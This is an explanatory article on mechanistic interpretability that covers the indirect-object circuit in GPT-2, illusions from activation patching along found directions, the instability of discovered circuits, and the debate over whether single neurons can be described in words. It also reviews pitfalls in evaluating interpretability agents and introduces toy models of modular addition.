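Given the text "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this the *indirect object identification* task, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. Their circuit contains seven classes of attention heads, the separate units that make up attention layers, with 26 heads in total. They checked whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, leaves nothing out and includes nothing unnecessary. The results supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps.

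In their account, some heads detect the repeated name. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 then add a signal to the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer adds its output to. The signal mostly amounts to "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name", depending on which is repeated. "Name mover" heads in later layers pick up this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the end.

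Activation patching can test where the model keeps the signal:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", and save the activations at one place in the network.
2. Run it on the base prompt, which has the names in the other order, but paste in the saved activations at that place.
3. Compare the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" with those from an ordinary run on the base prompt.

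The right answer to both prompts is "Mary". In the source prompt, the repeated name comes second, so its signal is "ignore the second name". The second name in the base prompt is Mary, so if the patch carries the signal across, the model should wrongly answer "John".

Without the patch, the right name's score leads the wrong name's by about 3.5 on average, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely (*e*³·⁵ ≈ 33). Makelov and colleagues measure how much of this lead a patch removes. At 100% the two names score equally, and above 100% the wrong one usually scores higher. They also count how often the model's answer flips to the wrong name.

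This looks like much better evidence than a probe could give, because a probe may detect the order of the names in activations that don't influence the answer. In a patched run, only the pasted activations differ, so they must have caused any change in the answer. But that doesn't show that the model uses those activations the same way in an unpatched run.

### How two useless directions make a useful one

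An MLP layer has thousands of activations, so researchers often want to find one direction within it that carries the signal. They can then patch only the amount of activation along that direction:

patched = base + (source · *v* − base · *v*) *v*

Here *v* is a direction of length 1, and everything at right angles to it keeps its value from the base run.

Suppose a component has only two activations. The first is −1 for one order of the names and 1 for the other, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second drives the output but is always zero on ordinary text. The activations are therefore (−1, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run.

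Now suppose we patch along *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The source's component along *v* is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2*v* = (1, 1) to the base, giving (0, 1). The second activation is now 1, so the output changes. If the two runs trade places, patching along *v* gives (0, −1) and pushes the output the other way, as we would expect from a direction that encodes the order of the names.

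Patching the first activation alone gives (1, 0), which has no effect because nothing reads that activation. Patching the second alone replaces zero with zero. The diagonal direction combines the correlation of the first activation and the influence of the second, although neither activation has both. Makelov and colleagues call the first activation's direction *disconnected* and the second's *dormant*. Patching along the diagonal produces (0, 1), a state that never occurs on ordinary text.

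A researcher is unlikely to pick such a direction by hand, but an automatic search might. Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find a direction that maximises the desired effect of patching along it. This objective doesn't favour directions the model normally uses. If there is one disconnected direction and one dormant direction, patching has the strongest effect along an equal mix of the two, as in the example.

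### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the MLP at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. This MLP sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected. Simple linear algebra can split any direction in that space into a disconnected part and the rest.

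DAS found a direction in this MLP, and another in the residual stream after the same layer:

| What the patch replaces | Share of the lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
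| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Yet patching one direction inside it removed nearly half the lead, which takes the odds from about 33 to 1 down to roughly 6 to 1. Most of that effect vanished without the disconnected part, although this part has no effect when patched alone. The residual-stream direction lost little in the same test. (No direction in the residual stream is cut off from everything later, so here "disconnected" means the part that three of the name mover heads can't read.)

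Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem. The team trained DAS on some names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the direction it found generalised to others. The problem showed up when they repeated the search on an MLP with random weights, adding the effect of each patch to the real layer's output, and found a direction that worked even better. The direction in the real MLP therefore seems to depend more on the layer's position than on what the layer learned. They argue that nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream will contain a similar direction.

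They also found such directions in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, when they patched between facts. A patch from "The Colosseum is in" could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP instead.

This may explain a finding by Peter Hase and colleagues about ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights. ROME's edits work even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits closely resemble an intervention on a single direction that relies on the direction's disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

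### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Several of DAS's developers responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information and argue that the test for an illusion also rejects sound explanations.

Wu and colleagues' example is a tiny network from the original paper. It turns an input *x* into three activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The third activation carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. But part of this direction is disconnected, because raising the third activation by 0.8 while lowering the second by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third activation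 changes the output from 1 to 5, while patching along the remainder changes it only to 1.8. By their calculation, the sound direction keeps only 20% of its effect.

That number depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. The patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and the remainder's length is only about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it takes the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, though, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also reaches 5 once its remainder is rescaled. The network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and every remainder points that way. An example this small can't show whether the test separates sound directions from illusory ones. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this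 network, since rotating the axes makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal.

The general point is stronger than the example. Ordinary inputs can vary along disconnected directions, so a sound direction may have a disconnected part, and removing that part may weaken the patch. A drop in effect therefore doesn't prove that the patch worked for the wrong reason, though it is grounds for suspicion.

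Wu and colleagues also think the effect in GPT-2 was too small to count as a finding. In an earlier study of another model, they had seen patches produce the predicted answer about 85% of the time, so they read 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the share of the lead removed can mislead, since a patch that lowers the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half the lead but changes nothing that matters. That is true, but here the odds fell from 33:1 to about 6:1, which is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues point out that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so one component may rarely flip the answer alone. Still, a researcher who insisted on a high flip rate would not have been fooled by the MLP direction.

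The complaint about the factual-recall experiment is more damaging, though it doesn't apply to the IOI experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction may only return the source prompt's answer and would probably fail on any other fact.

The two groups agree on most of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got flip rates of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to describe a direction that can change the answer but sits in a layer with little effect of its own. One possible explanation is that the MLP contains two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel out, and the patch disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this fits their results but find it unlikely, because the cancellation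 would have to be almost exact in one layer after another. The result with random weights makes it even harder to believe that the MLP learned these directions for the task. The patch shows that the direction can influence the answer, but the claim that the model relies on it needs further evidence.

### Two explanations of one behaviour

Separate teams can also reach contradictory findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and others (2023) and Stander and others (2024), that gave competing explanations of how networks learn group operations, the rules for combining elements in abstract algebra. According to Lan and colleagues, a 2025 paper by a different Wu and colleagues found that both papers were partly right, but that their experimental methods made them incomparable.

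Lan and colleagues propose three remedies:

- *Continuous review* would take place on a public platform, where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time. Much of this material now sits in social media threads and private messages.
- *Shared guidelines* would grow out of those discussions. The proposal compares them to medicine's GRADE framework for judging the quality of studies, and wants them to set minimal requirements.
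- *Source-based audits* would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

The platform has no users yet, and the proposal offers no evidence that it would work. The group-operations dispute doesn't support it very well either, because the answer came from a third research paper. A platform might have exposed the conflict sooner, but somebody would still have had to do the research. The proposal's best argument is that researchers now get little credit for checking a small part of someone else's paper, and public portfolios of reviews and replications might change that.

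### How much circuits change with the method and the data

Automated methods for finding circuits score every connection in a network by the effect of patching it, or by a fast approximation of that effect. They average these scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. Researchers compare two circuits by their overlap, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

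Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this overlap for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. It averaged 0.56 when they resampled the prompts and about 0.80 when they paraphrased them. In one of the Llama models, changing the settings could reduce a circuit's overlap with the median circuit to 0.07 on IOI and 0.09 on a year-comparison task. The IOI figure is less alarming than it looks because those circuits had about a dozen connections or fewer and were bad explanations to begin with, disagreeing with the full model on roughly 69% of prompts. The instability of the year-comparison circuits is more troubling because they disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts.

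In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small with the IOI task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time, and the median overlap between circuits was 4%.

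Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. About 60% of the circuits had either 10 or 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 connections that lay entirely inside one of 10,000 would still overlap with it by only 0.1%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at their layers, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The method therefore does better than chance, but more than a quarter of the pairs still disagreed about where in the network the behaviour takes place, even on the field's most studied task. Mahale tested only one model and one task.

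Some of the variation may be real. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), GPT-2 small used different circuits for different sentence templates, even when the grammatical task was the same. The circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. This seems at odds with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, perhaps because they averaged over whole datasets before comparing. If circuits generally depend on the template, "the circuit for IOI" may be the wrong thing to look for. Some of the variation is also noise. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher resampled the prompts, circuits found with a better scoring method were at least as stable as before. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models become steadily more stable with more data, and *Certified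 Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will survive limited changes to the dataset.

This matters less to people who want to use a circuit to change a model's behaviour than to people who want to know which parts of the model produce it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built steering vectors from circuits in Gemma-2-2B to reduce toxicity and flattery. With a new sample of examples, the circuits overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97. The vectors average over many features, so it makes little difference which connections the circuit includes. The comparison used only two samples.

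Unnatural activations may also mislead researchers when they choose between circuits. To compute the standard faithfulness score, researchers replace every signal from outside a circuit, for example with signals from another prompt, and check how closely the output still matches the full model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well. They suspected that the replacements put the remaining components in unfamiliar conditions, much as the patch in the two-activation example produces a state that never occurs naturally. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected misranked pairs, which supports this explanation.

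The measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it isn't independent of the problem. A score based on probabilities can also rank circuits differently from a count of matching answers even when neither is faulty. But the score's error rate depended heavily on the type of replacement. On the year-comparison task, the score favored the wrong circuit in pairs of deliberately altered circuits 4% of the time when signals were replaced with ones from other prompts, and 53% of the time when they were replaced with zeros.

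### Controls that would expose the false positive

The easiest control is to patch the whole component as well as the direction. In the two-activation example, this gives (1, 0) and has no effect, and in GPT-2 it gave −8%. When a direction has a strong effect but the whole component has none, another direction in the component could still be cancelling that effect. But researchers should first rule out the simpler explanation by removing the direction's disconnected part, rescaling what is left to length 1, and patching again.

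They should also check whether the patched state ever occurs naturally. The GPT-2 MLP's output barely depended on the order of the names before the patch, but afterward it depended on the order strongly and in the opposite direction. They can also repeat the search on a layer with random weights, which shows how large an effect the search can produce when the layer has learned nothing. The same kind of control revealed the problem with the SAE scores.

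If a direction passes these tests, researchers should also be able to identify which components write to it and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues found that only the heads known to write the name-order signal made a contribution to the residual-stream direction that varied with the order of the names. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one the name mover heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model computes at a token position passes through it and a patch there can't create a path that bypasses the normal one. Wu and colleagues would add that the training and test examples must be different, and that researchers should report how often the answer flips.

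For whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also suggest varying the settings and the type of intervention. Mahale proposes a stricter rule for regulatory evidence, in which the analyst lists every defensible combination of settings in advance and the claim counts only if a fixed share of them, at least 80%, lead to it. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 41% of the combinations led to the most common claim.

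## Whether single neurons can be described in words

A diagram of connected components explains very little until somebody says what each component does. Neurons are an attractive choice of component because they already exist in the model. If researchers could describe most neurons in a sentence each, they wouldn't have to train a sparse autoencoder and then worry about whether the features in its dictionary are real. Estimates of how many neurons can be described this way vary widely. A 2023 OpenAI project found good descriptions for about one neuron in sixty. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly nine in ten have one main job.

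### A different concept in each dataset

The usual way to describe a neuron is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) shows that this method can mislead. A neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could seem to encode a single simple concept when its top sentences came from one dataset, and a different simple concept when they came from another.

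The pattern in each dataset was real, so cherry-picking doesn't explain this. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed it to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the fact that common datasets each cover only a small part of English. Similar sentences get similar activations. A neuron's top sentences are those whose activations lie furthest along one direction, and within a single dataset they are often close neighbours, so they resemble one another whatever the neuron does. Suppose a neuron's top sentences are about sad endings in a collection of film reviews and about shipwrecks in an encyclopedia. A researcher who had only the film reviews would describe the neuron as responding to sad endings, and could confirm that description on thousands of unseen film reviews.

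Held-out prediction therefore protects against this mistake only if the held-out text is of a different kind. The illusion also appeared for combinations of neurons, so giving up on single neurons doesn't remove it. Even so, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists it among the observations that led researchers away from neurons.

### Scoring a description by simulation

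Reading top passages is slow, and people judge their own labels generously. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues (2023) automated both the reading and the judging with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for the roughly 307,000 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Bricken and colleagues later scored SAE entries in much the same way, with a model that writes a description and then predicts activations on other passages from the description alone, a step called *simulation*. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

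Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "trains to Boston run" are 0, 0, 8 and 0. A simulator given the explanation "names of cities" might predict 0, 0, 4 and 0, which would score 1 because the score is a correlation and ignores overall scale. A simulator given "words about travel" might predict 4, 0, 4 and 0, and the wrong prediction on "trains" would lower the score to 0.58.

Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure, which counted scores above 0.7 on a mixture of random passages and passages chosen because they strongly activated the neuron. The share was about 0.2% on random passages alone.

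A low score doesn't show that a neuron is meaningless. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern or simulated it badly, or the neuron may have had two clear functions that didn't fit into one sentence. Researchers soon used the same kind of score to compare neurons with alternative units. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that features from sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, scored better than neurons or random directions. One possible objection was that these features had a learned threshold that removed weak activations, while the neurons had none. The features still scored better without the threshold, but the question of how much weak activations should count became important again in 2026.

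### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network with more features than neurons stores them along directions that overlap a little.

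A network with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three features at angles of 120 degrees:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, a measurement along A gives 1, while measurements along B and C give −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only A. If A and B occur together, the measurements along A and B are each only 0.5, so the scheme works well only for features that rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions, so the network can represent many more features per dimension.

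The drawback is that neither neuron stands for a single feature. The first responds to all three, and the second to B and C with opposite signs. The network would work just as well if the three directions were rotated together, so the mixture in each neuron is arbitrary. If real networks are like this, knowing one thing that a neuron responds to barely helps researchers guess the others, and they need to untangle the features before they can study anything. This was the main argument for sparse autoencoders.

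### Cammarata's case against superposition

Cammarata argues that the field inferred superposition from too little evidence, some of it his own. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity, and that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the circuit showed ordinary generalisation. He never saw another such circuit and, as far as he knows, nobody has published one. The neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, he found that it responded to a V shape common to both.

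Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, which was a further reason for pessimism. He attributes this to faults in the architecture, which made the late layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the neurons look harder to interpret than they were. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

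Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The two accounts predict different results here. Under superposition, smaller networks should combine more unrelated features in each neuron. Cammarata instead found that neurons in small networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but that model sorts images into fixed categories, and a language model has to do a much greater variety of things.

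To explain the polysemanticity that remains, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the mixture arbitrary.

This kind of account is risky because a clever person can find a connection between almost any two things. The cat and car neuron may detect a V shape, or the V shape may be a story someone thought of after seeing the pictures. Watching a neuron during training is a better check, because "diy" has to appear before "do it yourself" if the account is right. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

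His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They count *neuron poles*, which need some explanation. In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(*g · x*) × (*u · x*)

Here *x* is the layer's input, and *g* and *u* are lists of weights. SiLU acts as a gate that outputs nearly zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as *u · x*. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Each sign is called a pole, and the two poles may serve different functions.

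Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on how far into the weak activations the auditor looks. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, nearly 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, but he calls these samples relatively small. He didn't want to give a single score, but did so because early reviewers felt lost without one.

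The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the rise between them doesn't measure progress on a single scale. The 2023 test required one sentence to predict a neuron's activations token by token, while the 2026 test requires only a judgement that a neuron's uses belong together, which is much easier to satisfy. The 2026 figure also comes from a newer model and better tools.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup that stands to gain if people believe models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a good reason to want outsiders to repeat the findings, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

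### Which activations a description has to cover

In November, Goodfire published a more technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its layers contain many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

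They first asked how many activations matter. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero during each run, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. They also report that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, a description of only the strong activations still covers most of what the neuron does.

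However, an average doesn't show how the increase in loss is spread across tokens. If every token started with the same loss, a 2.9% rise could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or it could mean that the loss doubled on 2.9% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. Safety researchers often care about rare cases, which such an average can hide.

Goodfire wasn't the first to find neurons sparse. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace circuits. But Goodfire's sparsity figures all come from one model. In inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group of outsiders fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9%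 to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. The number of neurons still rose, because the larger models have so many more of them:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

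Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when its shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token, unlike the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With it included, inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A rule that ranks all of the neurons together needs 12%.

The group also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons can look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. If an expert received only computer code, for example, none of its neurons could respond to poetry. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet run this check on Goodfire's model. The objection may not apply there, because the router's choice depends much less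 on the token.

### Predicting, simulating and triggering a neuron

Sparse activations could still be impossible to describe, so Tigges and colleagues traced what makes each neuron fire and which later components use its output. They grouped these small circuits into *modes*, or distinct computational roles. Two texts on different subjects can belong to one mode if the model uses the neuron the same way in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

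AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The evaluations include mode classification, which concerns telling a neuron's roles apart, and three tests with these headline results:

- In *detection*, a judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- In *simulation*, the judge predicted strong activations token by token, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real ones. This recovered 73% of the damage that silencing the neuron does, as a share of the damage that it was possible to restore.
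- In *input synthesis*, the description was enough to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these. Almost no random passage is about Colorado, so "Colorado", "the Rocky Mountains" and "American states" would all score well as descriptions. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. High accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 passages out of 100,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. The judge will catch 95 of the 100 but also flag about 5,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages will be correct.

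The simulation test improves on the 2023 score because a description can score well only if it captures something that later layers depend on. The 2023 score gave equal credit for predicting activations that the model hardly uses. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally, 2.010 with the neuron silenced, and 2.002 with the best possible simulation. Recovering 73% of the restorable 0.008 brings the loss down to about 2.004. However, the 73% result applies only to strong activations, and it leaves more than a quarter of the restorable loss unrecovered.

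Input synthesis is the hardest to dismiss as an after-the-fact story, because it tests whether the neuron fires on new text. A positive result shows that the description is right about what activates the neuron most strongly. It is weaker evidence about the neuron's other modes, where the BERT descriptions went wrong.

Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as a baseline for their analysis of modes. This control is important because Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that combinations of neurons can look as meaningful as single ones. But the headline figures of 95% and 73% aren't stated as gains over random directions. These figures also aren't a test of Cammarata's 90%, for which inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study.

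Some of the best outside support comes from Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which an automated description of its inputs leaves out. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Some of the polysemanticity in older studies may therefore have come from examining only a neuron's inputs or only its outputs.

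### Agents that may already know the answer

Goodfire could examine so many neurons because agents did much of the work. The agents' explanations need checking, but nobody has time to repeat the research. One popular check is to see whether an agent can reproduce findings that human experts have already published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and explain why it can mislead.

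Researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including the name-order circuit in GPT-2 small, and asked it to work out what each component did. In each round the agent studied its latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, such as activation patching on prompts it had written. It averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions each answer matched. By this measure the agent was competitive with the human experts, though its answers usually didn't match theirs perfectly.

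The agreement was less impressive than it first appeared. The agent's underlying model showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and for others it could infer the answer from superficial cues without relying on the experiments. A language model that has read about GPT-2's name mover heads can label a late attention head "copies the other name" before running any experiments. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well as the agent. The agent's own experiments may have added little, or this kind of test may be unable to detect what they added.

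The published answers weren't always reliable either. One attention head in Pythia-160M had the label "previous-token head", which means it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent would have scored better by repeating the label than by reporting the evidence.

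They propose a test that needs no expert answers. It relies on the idea that if two components do the same job, one should be able to replace the other. They present the test as a first step that doesn't solve every problem they found.

Goodfire's tests avoid the worst form of this problem, because no earlier paper lists a Qwen3.6 neuron's activations on a new passage for the judge to recall. The judge can still make informed guesses in the detection test, where a vague description and common sense may be enough. Giving the judge a similar neuron's description instead, and measuring how far its accuracy falls, would show how much the details contribute.

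### From a neuron to a behaviour

The critics mostly object to what people concluded from the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Nanda was already sceptical of the larger goal. In December 2025, he and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

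Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable because they measure different things. Hilton's figure is a rough guess at how much of a model's computation people can explain, while Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles with one main job. Even an accurate description of every neuron wouldn't by itself explain how the model works. In the Dallas example, a neuron accurately described as "Texas" wouldn't show whether the model reached Austin through Texas or through its memorised shortcut. The John neuron shows what pushes the model towards "John", but not how the model recognised that the text was about the Gospels.

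Some of the computation happens outside MLP neurons. The circuit for choosing between Mary and John in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, so even a full set of neuron descriptions would leave most of it unexplained. Neurons also pass information through the residual stream, which may be far more tangled than they are. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. But she still expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. In GPT-2 small, for example, the 36,864 MLP neurons across 12 layers all write to a stream with only 768 dimensions.

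The number of neurons is another obstacle. If 3% of the active poles in the largest Gemma 3 model were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, that would be more than 8,000 of the 286,000 neurons it needs for each token. Even with descriptions of the other 97%, somebody would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Cammarata accepts that his finding is not a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts gives some grounds for optimism. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can at least understand them individually.

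Descriptions of single neurons can be useful before anyone has explained a whole behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them directly as detectors of harmful text and as steering vectors. The detectors generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. The steering vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons might therefore be a reasonable choice for detection when a team has no labelled data.

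All of this evidence comes from models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with secret architectures, but expects that at least some of them do.

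## Circuit findings carried from small models to large ones

The most complete explanation anyone has given of a neural network describes a *toy model*, a very small network trained on a simple task so that people can study it completely. This one adds whole numbers and has about 200,000 weights, while the largest language models have more than a million times as many. The first part of the second fear is that findings from toy models may not hold in much larger ones. Since 2022, researchers have looked for mechanisms similar to those in toy models, often with the same tools, in models of 13, 70 and 284 billion weights and in commercial models whose size is secret.

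### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The main network was trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and got the others wrong. Much later in training, it fairly suddenly began to get the others right too, which researchers call *grokking*.

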